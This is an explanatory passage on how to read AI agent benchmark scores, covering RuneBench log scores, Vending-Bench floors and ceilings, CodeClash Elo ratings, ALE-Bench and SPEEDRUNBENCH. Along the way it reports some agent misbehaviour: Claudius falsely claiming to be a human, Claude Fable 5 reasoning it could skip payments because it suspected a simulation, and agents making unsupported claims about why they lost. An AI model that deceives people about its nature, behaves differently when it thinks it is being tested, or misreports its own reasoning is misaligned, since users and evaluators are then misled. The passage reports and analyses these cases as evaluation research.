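This equal treatment is the main argument for a log score. The game's makers set some skills to give far more XP per minute than others, so an ordinary mean would mostly reflect those skills. With the log score, doubling the rate in any one of the 16 skills adds about 0.043 to the total, as long as the starting rate is well above 1.

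### Reading a gap between two log scores

Suppose one model has a log score of 7.3 and another has 6.9. These correspond to typical rates of about 1,480 and 990 XP a minute. The scores differ by 0.4, so the first model's rate is about 1.5 times the second's (2.718^0.4 = 1.49).

Printing these log scores as 7.3% and 6.9% is misleading, because they are not out of 100. One model earns XP 49% faster than the other, but the percent signs make it look as if both failed more than nine-tenths of the test and finished less than half a percentage point apart. Dividing the scores is also wrong, since 7.3 / 6.9 gives a lead of only 6%. Someone who makes either mistake with a series of model releases will greatly underestimate how fast the scores are rising.

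The conversion from gaps to ratios is the same anywhere on the scale.

| Gap in log score | Ratio of typical rates |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.3 | 10 |

These ratios apply only to natural logarithms. On a base-10 scale, a gap of 0.4 would mean a factor of about 2.5, so it helps to check which base a benchmark uses.

A model whose typical rate is 1.5 times another's may not be 1.5 times as fast in every skill. The gap would also be 0.4, but the lead much less impressive, if the two models had identical rates in 15 skills and differed only in the last, where one earned nothing and the other earned about 600 XP a minute.

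### How much one failure costs

A failed run lowers an average of log scores much more than it lowers an ordinary mean of the rates. Suppose a model scores 7 in each of 16 skills, which corresponds to about 1,100 XP a minute. If one run earns nothing, that skill scores 0 instead of 7, and the average falls by 7/16, or 0.44. The average would fall by the same amount if the model were 35% slower in every skill. With an ordinary mean, the failed run would lower the score by only 6%.

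Weighting failure heavily makes sense if the benchmark is meant to reward breadth, since an agent that cannot train one skill at all has a real gap. It is harder to defend when the zero is a false negative. Bittker says RuneBench has some false negatives, and with few runs per skill, a single one could easily decide which of two similar models ranks higher.

The "1 +" in the formula also affects the penalty. It is there because zero has no logarithm, and it gives a rate of zero a score of zero. But its effect depends on the units. If RuneBench used XP per hour, each successful skill in this example would score about 11.1 instead of 7, and the failure would lower the overall score as much as halving the rate in every skill.

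The choice of units can change which model wins. A rival that fails in one skill but earns 70% more in each of the other 15 beats the model with 16 equal skills by 7.06 to 7.00 when earnings are measured per minute, but loses by 10.90 to 11.09 when they are measured per hour. A careful reader would therefore look at the separate skill scores, and check whether either model has a zero, before relying on a small lead.

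Repeated runs raise a similar problem. If a model earns 0 in one attempt at a skill and 1,096 XP a minute in another, a tester could average the rates first, which gives 548 and a log score of 6.3, or take the logarithm of each attempt and average those, which gives 3.5. Averaging the rates first counts the failure as half the output lost, while averaging the logarithms penalises it much more heavily, as a serious sign of unreliability. Both methods are legitimate, but a results page needs to specify which one it uses.

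### Adding up the peaks

A different summary of RuneBench adds the peak rates together. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark leaders, listed a "Total Peak XP Rate" of 7,400 XP a minute for GPT-5.6 Sol on 11 July 2026, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 6,370. In another newsletter, Doroshenko gives GLM-5.2 a total of 3,230, placing it fourth among 25 entries. This measure uses only the peak rate from each run, so it differs from the total XP that Bittker abandoned.

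GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 is 16% by this measure, but the totals don't show whether it came from all the skills or from one. Suppose, for illustration, that one model earned 200 XP a minute in each of 15 skills and 4,400 in the last, and that another earned 300 in each of the 15 and 1,870 in the last. Their totals would be 7,400 and 6,370, matching the published figures. Their log scores would be 5.50 and 5.82, so the model with the lower total would have the higher log score, by a margin equivalent to a 38% higher rate in every skill. The real skill scores may be very different, but the example shows that a ranking by one summary can't be inferred from a ranking by the other.

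The two summaries limit each other, so readers can use them to catch errors. A geometric mean can never exceed an ordinary mean. If a total of 7,400 covers 16 skills, the ordinary mean is 462.5 and the log score cannot be higher than 6.14. A log score of 7.3 requires a total of at least 23,700, so a total of 7,400 and a log score of 7.3 quoted for the same model could not both describe the same runs in the same units. One possible cause would be a mix of real and game time, since measuring XP per real minute on a server at eight times normal speed adds about 2.1 to the log score.

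## Finding the floor and ceiling of a score without a maximum

Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $8,018. To judge whether that is a good result, a reader needs to know what an agent would earn by doing nothing, by following a simple rule, by playing as well as a competent person, and by following a very good strategy. In the fishing game, three of these are easy to work out. Doing nothing earns 0 coins, fishing by hand earns 100, and building the boat and testing the grounds earns 420. Someone would have to watch people play to learn what a competent person would earn.

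### What each comparison can show

The floor is the score of an agent that does nothing. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its machine, so an idle agent would run out of money after 250 days. The simulation would end soon afterwards, because it stops once an agent has failed to pay for more than 10 days in a row. The floor is therefore zero, not $500, and an agent that finishes the year with exactly $500 has made $730 from trading to cover the fees. A score above the floor shows that the agent did some useful business, but not that the business was hard to run.

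To see how much of a score comes from the task being easy, testers could run a short program that reorders the same ten products whenever stock runs low, adds a fixed markup and never negotiates. A model that earns no more than this program has gained nothing from its planning, however large its balance. The comparison depends on how much the program's author already knew, though, because a program that starts with an honest supplier's address skips one of the harder parts of the game.

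A human baseline shows what an ordinarily competent person scores, and whether anyone can play well through the interface. It needs several people with the same tools, instructions and time as the agents. Human scores vary with skill and practice, and the gap between a beginner's first attempt and an expert's tenth may be larger than the gap between two models.

The score that a very good strategy would earn shows how much the current leaders could still improve. Someone usually has to calculate this score because nobody has played that well, so its accuracy depends on the assumptions in the calculation. It is not a maximum, since a cleverer strategy might beat it.

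### The original benchmark and its one human player

In the 2025 version of Vending-Bench, the agent also started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It searched the web for wholesalers and ordered from them by email, and GPT-4o wrote their replies. A second model played a human helper who stocked the machine's 12 slots, set prices and collected the cash.

Backlund and Petersson simulated the customers with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o generated a reference price, the number of items sold per day at that price, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, daily sales of six and an elasticity of −1.5. If an agent charges $2.50, which is 25% above the reference price, sales fall by 37.5%, to fewer than four a day. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and range of products, and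 adds some noise.

Most of the evidence suggests that agents don't fail because of the 30,000-token limit on their memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before that point. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less. Claude also wrote a long summary every day but never read any of them again.

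Most of the failures began when a confirmation email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. A person would probably have waited or checked again. In its worst run, Claude tried to close the business and then reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. o3-mini started typing its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them, and could not use a tool for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but recovered hundreds of messages later when it noticed the date on a delivery email.

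These runs show a problem with the original floor. Each run was limited to a number of messages, and time moved forward only when the agent used a tool, so an agent that refused to act kept most of its money. Claude's worst run sold nothing and finished with $476, while GPT-4o sold an average of 258 items and finished with $335. The fee also affected behaviour in a way the designers may not have expected. When they removed it for GPT-4o mini, sales did not improve, because the agent got stuck waiting for the next day.

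The human baseline comes from one person who played for five hours through a chat window, with no prior knowledge of the task. They reached day 67, sold 344 items and finished with a net worth of $844. Claude averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907, but o3-mini finished ahead of the human only because it got through more days with the same number of messages. The human gained about $5.10 a day. o3-mini gained $407 in total and kept selling for an average of 86 days, so it gained at most $4.70 a day. Claude's lead is more convincing, because it would have gained $7.70 a day even if all its runs had lasted 222 days, the longest any of the main models managed.

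The player negotiated prices and tried a wide range of products but, unlike Claude, did not notice that sales were better on certain days. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any number of attempts. That is plausible, since a person is unlikely to mistake a parking fee for a crime and report it to the FBI, but it is a guess based on one attempt. We can't tell from one beginner what an experienced shopkeeper would earn, or how much earnings would vary between shopkeepers.

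The same attempt gives a rough idea of what a simple rule might earn. The player made about $1.40 per item before paying the fee. A program that took 30 days to get going and then sold ten items a day at that profit would finish the year with about $4,500. The ten items a day are invented, and the suppliers in the second version are harder to deal with, so the true figure could be much lower. It would still be worth measuring, because if a program with no planning could finish with $4,500, a model's balance of $5,000 would not be very impressive.

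### Vending-Bench 2 and its leaderboard

The second version simulates a year, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and, on average, 60 to 100 million output tokens. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and deliver another. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and the leaderboard reports the mean of five runs.

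Balances from the second version are not comparable with scores from the first, which also counted unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini in 2025 finished with more cash than the $500 it started with. Much of the wealth in Claude's best run was stock in storage, which the second version would not have counted.

Gemini 3 Pro led the new benchmark in November 2025, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 overtook it in February 2026, as Futurism reported. Claude Opus 4.7 later raised the record to $10,937, and Claude Opus 5 raised it by only about 2% more. GPT-6 Astra then reached $15,515 in September 2026, almost double the February record. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive records and finds a rise of $822 a month, though individual gains were uneven.

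The newest models have not always done best. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which averages six runs per model instead of five, reports a balance of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, below its predecessor's $11,182. GPT-6 Sol, with $14,428, came second to Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the table in 12th place in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

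### Reconstructing the $63,000 estimate

When Andon Labs released the benchmark, it calculated that a "good" strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in a year. The exact product is $62,212, or $62,712 with the agent's starting $500. The calculation counts no profit from the first 63 days, which are left for finding suppliers and learning what sells.

The daily figure also depends on assumptions about what the agent sells, how many it sells, and what it pays for them. An invented example shows how much these assumptions matter. If the agent buys an item for $4 and sells 52 a day at $8 each, its daily profit is $208, or $206 after the fee. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the selling price and the number of sales the same.

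| Assumption changed | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $62,700 | – |
| The agent needs 30 days to learn, not 63 | $69,500 | +11% |
| The agent needs 120 days to learn | $51,000 | −19% |
| The supplier charges $5, not $4 | $47,000 | −25% |
| The supplier charges $6 | $31,300 | −50% |
| The supplier charges $2 | $94,100 | +50% |

The purchase price matters most. An agent loses more by paying an extra dollar per item than by taking almost twice as long to learn the game. This fits Andon Labs' observation that the top models are good at getting low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Relying on the purchase price also makes the estimate uncertain, because the suppliers are themselves language models and nobody knows how low a skilled negotiator could push their prices.

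Even $94,100 might be too low, because a bolder agent could earn more from the same 12 slots if the simulated customers would buy goods that cost much more than snacks. Backlund and Petersson wrote that the original benchmark's score had no defined upper limit. They proposed treating the benchmark as saturated once models consistently exploited the rules of the simulation and their runs differed little. This test is based on how agents play, so it can be applied without estimating the ceiling.

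### What a share of the estimate means

Dividing each balance by $63,000 puts the leaderboard on a more familiar scale.

| Model | Mean final balance | Mean gain per day | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 | 24.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 | 14.7% |
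| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $21 | 12.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | $13 | 8.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | −$1 | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6's balance of $8,000 was far better than an idle agent's and probably better than a simple rule would achieve, but its daily profit was about a tenth of that in the "good" strategy. Andon Labs attributed most of the gap in late 2025 to models not yet applying analytical skills well, and less of it to their failing to stay on task. GPT-6 Astra's $41 a day suggests that much of this gap remains.

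Epoch AI goes further, describing the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach and concluding that "even top models capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". This conclusion is too strong, because the $63,000 is a calculated estimate that no person is reported to have scored. The only human result Backlund and Petersson describe for either version is the beginner's $844. If that player had kept gaining $5.10 a day for a year, they would have finished with about $2,400, or 4% of the estimate, but that would not mean they had 4% of human ability.

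The share also depends on the estimate. In the invented breakdown, Astra's share would be 50% if suppliers would not go below $6, and 16% if they would accept $2. Profit does not rise in proportion to skill, either. Slightly better negotiation might double an agent's margin, while much better planning might add only a few weeks of sales.

The choice of floor also affects comparisons between models. Astra earned 1.7 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 when measured from zero, and 2.3 times as much when measured from the simple rule's hypothetical $4,500. Both ratios are correct, but the second is more useful because it comes closer to measuring how much each model's own decisions added. Running a simple program on the benchmark would cost very little and would be the easiest way to make the leaderboard more informative.

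### Project Vend and other real shops

None of these comparisons shows whether an agent that does well in the simulation could run a real shop. Andon Labs and Anthropic began to test this in 2025. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. Its instructions, similar to the benchmark's, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Its tools, listed in Willison's *Project Vend*, included notes, web search, control over prices and access to customers through the office's messaging system.

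Claudius lost money at first. It also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let the staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Agents in the original simulation had also come to believe plainly false things and acted on them. But the simulation could not show whether an agent would give in to requests for discounts, because its customers were modelled by a formula and could not ask for anything. In the real shop, customers asked for engraved tungsten cubes and lower prices, and an agent trained to be helpful had difficulty refusing.

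By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at more than $14,000. This shows that agents can keep real customers buying, but not that they can do so profitably or without people, because the figure is sales rather than profit and the agents could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines and help with orders. The designers used what they learned from these machines to build the second version of the benchmark, adding difficult suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. An agent's success with these known problems in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that it can handle problems nobody has added yet.

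Another shop, a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, failed more completely. Two agents took it over with $1,000, one to run it and the other to act as its chief executive. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. An agent in the simulation can also waste money on stock that nobody wants, but the simulated customers don't try to talk it into bad purchases.

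In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The rent is $7,500 a month, or about $247 a day, which is more than the $206 a day in the "good" Vending-Bench strategy. Rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months. Backlund and Petersson told Observer that they wanted to find out what Luna could handle, not to maximise retail profit, so the shop's accounts would be a poor measure of its success. Luna also manages staff, which the vending simulation doesn't involve. In a talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Petersson described how the agents running this shop and a café in Stockholm advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired people.

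The worst results so far come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit. Fifteen businesses on the benchmark's page had made 12 sales between them, and all had lost money, for a total loss of $2,742. Some may have opened only recently, and most new businesses lose money at the start, but ten of the 15 had no customers at all. Vending-Bench 2 leaves out the work of finding customers, which is one of the hardest parts of running a real business. Its simulation supplies the demand, so an agent with a stocked machine and sensible prices is almost certain to make sales.

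The simulation can also make a model's score too low. Petersson argued in his talk that models behave differently when they suspect a simulation, and showed Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because its customers were not real. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, including the three values behind each product's sales. It assumed that a supplier's closure was a trap and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and bargained weakly. If suspicion caused that caution, its 12th place understates how well it would run a shop it believed was real. But Fable 5.2 may simply be a cautious trader, and its balance is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

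Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on its general index of capabilities. The tasks were office work rather than running a shop, so the results cannot confirm or refute the Vending-Bench ranking.

The real shops differ from the simulation and from one another in their models, starting money, customers and amount of human help, so they cannot show whether a higher simulated balance leads to a higher real one. Andon Labs could test this by giving several models identical machines in similar offices, with the same help, for the same few months, and checking whether their ranking by profit matched the leaderboard.

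## Scoring agents against opponents and human contestants

A benchmark doesn't need a floor or a ceiling if it ranks agents by whom they beat. Chess ratings work this way, and calculating them doesn't require knowing what perfect chess looks like. CodeClash ranks models against each other, and ALE-Bench ranks them against human contestants. Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation.

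### How a rating works and what it depends on

The usual method is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200. The exponent is −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. Over 100 games, that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

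The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. The average rating is therefore arbitrary, and Yang and colleagues set it at 1,200 for CodeClash. A rating cannot show absolute progress by itself, because if every model improved so evenly that each still beat the others as often as before, every rating would stay the same.

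An agent's rating can fall when the agent has not changed. The top model in CodeClash has 1,389 points. If a ninth model joined with a rating 400 points above that, and the testers reset the average to 1,200, every existing model would lose about 65 points.

An agent's rating also depends on the mix of opponents. Suppose three agents play rock, paper, scissors, and one always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three have the same rating. If two more agents join and always play scissors, the rock player moves to the top with three wins and one loss, and the paper player drops to the bottom with one win and three losses. Several models from one company could distort ratings in the same way if they tend to play alike, and three of the eight models in CodeClash came from OpenAI.

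### Tournaments between programs in CodeClash

Each CodeClash tournament pits two agents against each other in one of six arenas. In BattleSnake, their programs steer snakes around a grid, and in Core War, each program is written to crash the other inside a shared block of memory. The other arenas are Halite (capturing territory), poker, RoboCode (tank duels) and RobotRumble (battles between teams of robots).

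Both agents start with the same simple working program, the game's documentation and the tools to run practice matches. They edit their programs separately, and the arena then runs the two programs against each other, usually 1,000 times, to decide who wins the round. A program that doesn't run loses to one that does. Before the next round, the software copies the match logs into each agent's folder. Each agent keeps only its files between rounds, and it normally can't see its opponent's code.

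Each pair of the eight models played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. The ratings below come from the tournament results.

| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,389 | 1,641 | 1,248 |
| GPT-5 | 1,360 | 1,199 | 1,599 |
| o3 | 1,343 | 1,348 | 1,277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,223 | 1,339 | 1,233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,200 | 926 | 1,429 |
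| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,125 | 1,043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1,004 | 1,170 | 886 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 29 points overall, which implies that it would win about 54% of their tournaments. But Claude's lead in Core War implies a 93% win rate in that arena, while GPT-5's lead in poker implies an 88% win rate for GPT-5. The overall order depends heavily on which six games the designers chose, and another poker-like arena could easily have put GPT-5 first.

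### How the agents' code and strategy developed

The agents' folders became messier as the tournaments went on. In most human-managed projects, the number of files created levels off once the structure is in place, but here it rose almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and didn't use 18 of them after the round in which it wrote them. o3 created fewer than five. Both models ranked in the top three, so the rating is a poor measure of whether an agent writes maintainable code. Clutter might hurt results more over 150 rounds than it did over 15.

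Agents also did badly after a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, the win rate fell from 65% overall to 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude won less than 15% of the time and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reconsider a failed strategy.

That is probably true, but part of the drop occurs simply because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then meets the same opponent in the next round. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds against weak opponents and 47% against strong ones, and meets each kind equally often. It wins 71% of rounds overall, but only 51% of those that follow a loss, even though its chance against any given opponent never changes. A better test would compare each model's results after a loss with its usual results against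 that opponent.

The records of the runs give more direct evidence of poor strategy. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review them and checked a sample of its judgements against human ones. In more than 65% of rounds, each model outside the Claude family made edits that were not supported by anything it had read or tested. In 46% of BattleSnake rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost, often after reading only the first lines of one log. o3's edits were among the least well founded, with almost 80% unsupported, yet it came third. An agent can therefore rank highly without studying its defeats if few of its opponents do so.

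In a further test, three of the models could read their opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99.3% of rounds and won slightly fewer rounds than before, while GPT-5 looked at it in only 12.8% and won more than before. How a model used the code therefore mattered more than whether it had access to it.

### Human-written programs as opponents

The abstract of Yang and colleagues' ICML 2026 paper claims that "top models lose every round against expert human programmers". This is broader than the result behind it, which is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program in one arena. The defeat is more striking because Claude could revise its program after every round, while the human's program stayed the same.

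Yang and colleagues then tested models on two ladders of human-written programs, 58 in RobotRumble and 264 in Core War. A model played seven rounds against each program and had to beat it before moving up. No model reached the top of either ladder. The paper calls GPT-5 mini's ranks of 57 and 260 the best results, which is probably a mistake. If rank 1 is the strongest program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got furthest in RobotRumble, at rank 43, and GPT-5 got furthest in Core War, at rank 201, both about a quarter of the way up. That reading fits the paper's statements that a substantial gap to human experts remains and that the ladder results broadly match the main ranking.

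A ladder also solves the problem of the shifting pool, because the human-written programs never change. These results come from models released in 2025. If a newer model climbed to rank 100 in Core War, that would be progress regardless of how other models performed.

### Ranking models among contestants in ALE-Bench

ALE-Bench uses 40 problems from contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese company. None of the problems has a known best answer. In one problem, the entrant's program receives a long list of deliveries, picks a set number of them, and plans as short a route as it can that visits each pickup point before its drop-off. The contests last either about four hours or one to two weeks, and each usually attracts around 1,000 people.

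The agent reads the problem, writes a program, tests it on sample cases and revises it as often as time allows. After the agent submits its final version, the benchmark runs the program on hidden cases and calculates the rank its score would have earned in the original contest. It then converts that rank to a value called performance, which usually falls between 0 and 3,500. The human average is 1,260.

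Imajuku and colleagues tested models in 2025, so the results below are now mainly of historical interest.

| System | Problems | Average performance | Place among contestants | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high, one answer | 40 | 1,044 | – | $0.73 |
| o4-mini-high, four hours of revision | 40 | 1,520 | Top 22% | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, four hours of revision | 10 | 1,198 | Top 54% | $11.10 |
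| ALE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, four hours | 10 | 1,879 | Top 7% | $100.33 |

ALE-Agent is a harness that Imajuku and colleagues built for these contests. Its prompts explain standard optimisation techniques, and it develops many candidate programs in parallel, about 1,000 per problem. The same Gemini model averaged only 903 in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, apparently because it often stopped early. ALE-Agent more than doubled that score but spent about 30 times as much per problem.

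AtCoder also gives each contestant an overall rating, which makes AI systems look stronger than their average performance does. o4-mini-high's rating of 2,104 would put it in the top 12% of people, compared with the top 22% by average performance. AtCoder designed the rating to reward strong results without punishing weak ones, so that people would not be afraid to enter. o4-mini-high did very well on a few problems but was unremarkable on many, reaching a performance of 1,600 on only 32.5% of problems, compared with 56% for people with similar ratings. Imajuku and colleagues sensibly recommend average performance for comparing AI systems.

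Models did worse in the long contests. ALE-Agent averaged 2,285 on short problems and 1,474 on long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that trying hundreds of programs gives models an advantage over people in a four-hour contest, but does not make up for the more sophisticated solutions that people develop over a week or two. But the models had only four hours for the long problems too, so the results don't show how they would have done with as much time as the human entrants had.

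The human entries don't change, so a rise in average performance shows real improvement on these problems, unless a model has already seen the solutions. Imajuku and colleagues found no jump in performance on contests held before a model's training data ended, and a contest organiser found no sign of copying in the 12 best programs. Those checks covered models from 2025. All 40 contests took place by April 2025, so a newer model could have read discussions of every one. The single-answer results on Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), updated in March 2026, are medians of 15 attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the 2025 paper.

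### AI agents in live contests

A live contest avoids the problem of remembered solutions, because nobody has published any yet. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that helped create ALE-Bench, has entered its agent in several such contests with AtCoder's permission. In May 2025, the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

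Sakana AI's agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people on 14 December 2025. The contestants' programs had to plan investments in machines that produced apples, machines that built those machines, and so on. Sakana AI reports that the agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then immediately took first place in the provisional standings. It made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, and the attempt cost about $1,300. The result therefore reflects the combination of a harness, two companies' models and a large budget, and Sakana AI says it does not yet know which parts of the design mattered most.

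The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected it to be hard for language models. He was stunned by the result and said the agent had found a clever method he had not anticipated. The agent could rebuild large parts of its investment plan at once, which kept it from getting stuck on a mediocre one. But Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, noted that the human runner-up had also used large changes of this kind. The algorithm, which Sakana AI calls novel, did go beyond the expected solution, but a person came up with much the same idea in the same four hours. Nochide also thought people were still better at the first stage of the solution, which builds an initial plan.

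One win in a series of contests is a poor guide to how the agent usually does. After the December contest, its rating was 2,592, which placed it 66th among active contestants. Even that may overstate its usual performance, because the rating favours an entrant's best results. Sakana AI says its next goals are consistency and contests lasting several days or more.

OpenAI has also entered AtCoder's world finals. Its system came second in the ten-hour optimisation final in 2025, after losing an early lead to a contestant known as Psyho. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes a win in 2026, by 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The headline doesn't mention that this win came in the Algorithm Division, where each answer is right or wrong. The win is impressive evidence of problem-solving but little evidence of skill at open-ended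 optimisation. The two-day contest in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* is a better test of that. It also included a match against an OpenAI agent, with a bonus of 600,000 yen for anyone who won the contest and beat the agent.

### Racing against speedrun records

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and the records for popular games reflect decades of shared discoveries. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues) tests whether agents can speedrun ten games, including Super Mario, Pokémon and several less famous open-source games. The score is the number of frames the agent needs to reach a goal, so lower is better. At about 60 frames a second, 3,600 frames take about a minute.

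The benchmark has three settings. In the online setting, the agent sees the screen and chooses its next few button presses as the game runs. In the two offline settings, "scratch" and "seed", the agent writes a complete list of button presses, the game replays the list, and the agent learns either when it reached the goal or that it failed. It then edits the list and tries again, usually for 200 turns. In the scratch setting the agent has to find a route by itself, while in the seed setting it starts from a slow run that already works.

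Three models earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue in the online setting. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. A pass/fail test would have given all three the same result. A human player reached the badge in about 40,435 frames during a record run of the whole game. That player was not trying to get the first badge as early as possible, so the real gap between the models and humans may be slightly larger.

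In the offline settings, a working example often held agents back. All 11 agents started from a 9,498-frame run of a level in SuperTux, a game similar to Super Mario, and the best shortened it only to 8,412 frames. Eight agents also completed the level from scratch, and the slowest took 2,405 frames. Agents with the example made small edits to a bad route, while agents without it had to look for their own. The example still helped the other three agents, which never completed the level without it.

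The number of practice attempts mattered even more. When agents could test many versions per turn, GLM 5.2 came close to the human record on the first level of Super Mario Land. An agent with that many attempts is more like a player who builds a run frame by frame with software than one who plays with a controller, so software-assisted records would be a fairer comparison.

Fujinuma and colleagues also compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous game. The best agent improved on its starting run by 24.4% in Pokémon but only 5.9% in Tuxemon. They attribute the difference to the amount of writing about Pokémon in training data. That may be part of the reason, but the starting runs also differed. In the Pokémon starting run, the player's team was knocked out twice, and Kimi K3 made most of its gain by avoiding one of those defeats. Spotting such an obvious mistake doesn't take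 much knowledge of speedrunning, and Kimi K3's improved run was still about three times as long as the record.

### Matching a record or finding something new

Suppose the record for a level is 2,000 frames. One agent copies the published route perfectly and matches the record. Another plays less precisely and takes 2,200 frames, but finds a shortcut no player has recorded, which would cut 50 frames from the record run. The first agent scores better even though only the second discovered something new. Human players still make such discoveries. Fujinuma and colleagues mention a Super Mario Bros. glitch that a player found 40 years after the game's release.

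Fujinuma and colleagues came closest to testing for discovery when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a very fast run of the whole of Super Mario Bros. and 200 turns to improve it. The agent cut three frames, or a twentieth of a second, from the run's 18,834 frames. In another test, an agent combined two fast runs into one that was 26 frames shorter than the better of the two, though combining runs can save time without any new technique. Both results are real improvements to highly polished runs. However, the 18,834-frame run dates from 2003 and players have since beaten it, so the agent may have rediscovered or remembered something they already knew.

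### What a gain would show

An agent that gains 100 Elo points against other models may have improved, or its new opponents may be weaker. Testers could largely settle which by keeping a few old programs in the pool as fixed opponents. If the agent also beat those more often than before, its programs would have improved.

A higher rank in ALE-Bench means that an agent would have beaten more of the human contestants, which is easier to relate to human skill. But it does not show that the agent learns or plans as they do, since the agent may have tried 1,000 programs where they tried ten. An agent that wins narrowly also gets the same rank as one that wins by a huge margin, so comparisons between agents that place first should use the raw scores for each problem.

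Frames are an absolute measure, so a faster speedrun is an improvement regardless of how others perform. But some frames are much harder to save than others. Avoiding one defeat in Pokémon can save thousands of frames, while saving the last three in a polished run may take a new idea. Even a record run might rely on known techniques and perfect timing, so an experienced speedrunner would have to watch it to tell whether the agent had found anything new.

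## Telling a difference between models from noise and set-up

GPT-6 Astra's average balance on Vending-Bench 2 is $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol's is $14,428. The gap of $1,087 may mean that Astra manages the business better, or only that its runs were luckier. In many other comparisons, the models also had different harnesses, settings or limits. A reader can credit a gap to the model only after ruling out luck and set-up.

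### Why long runs vary so much

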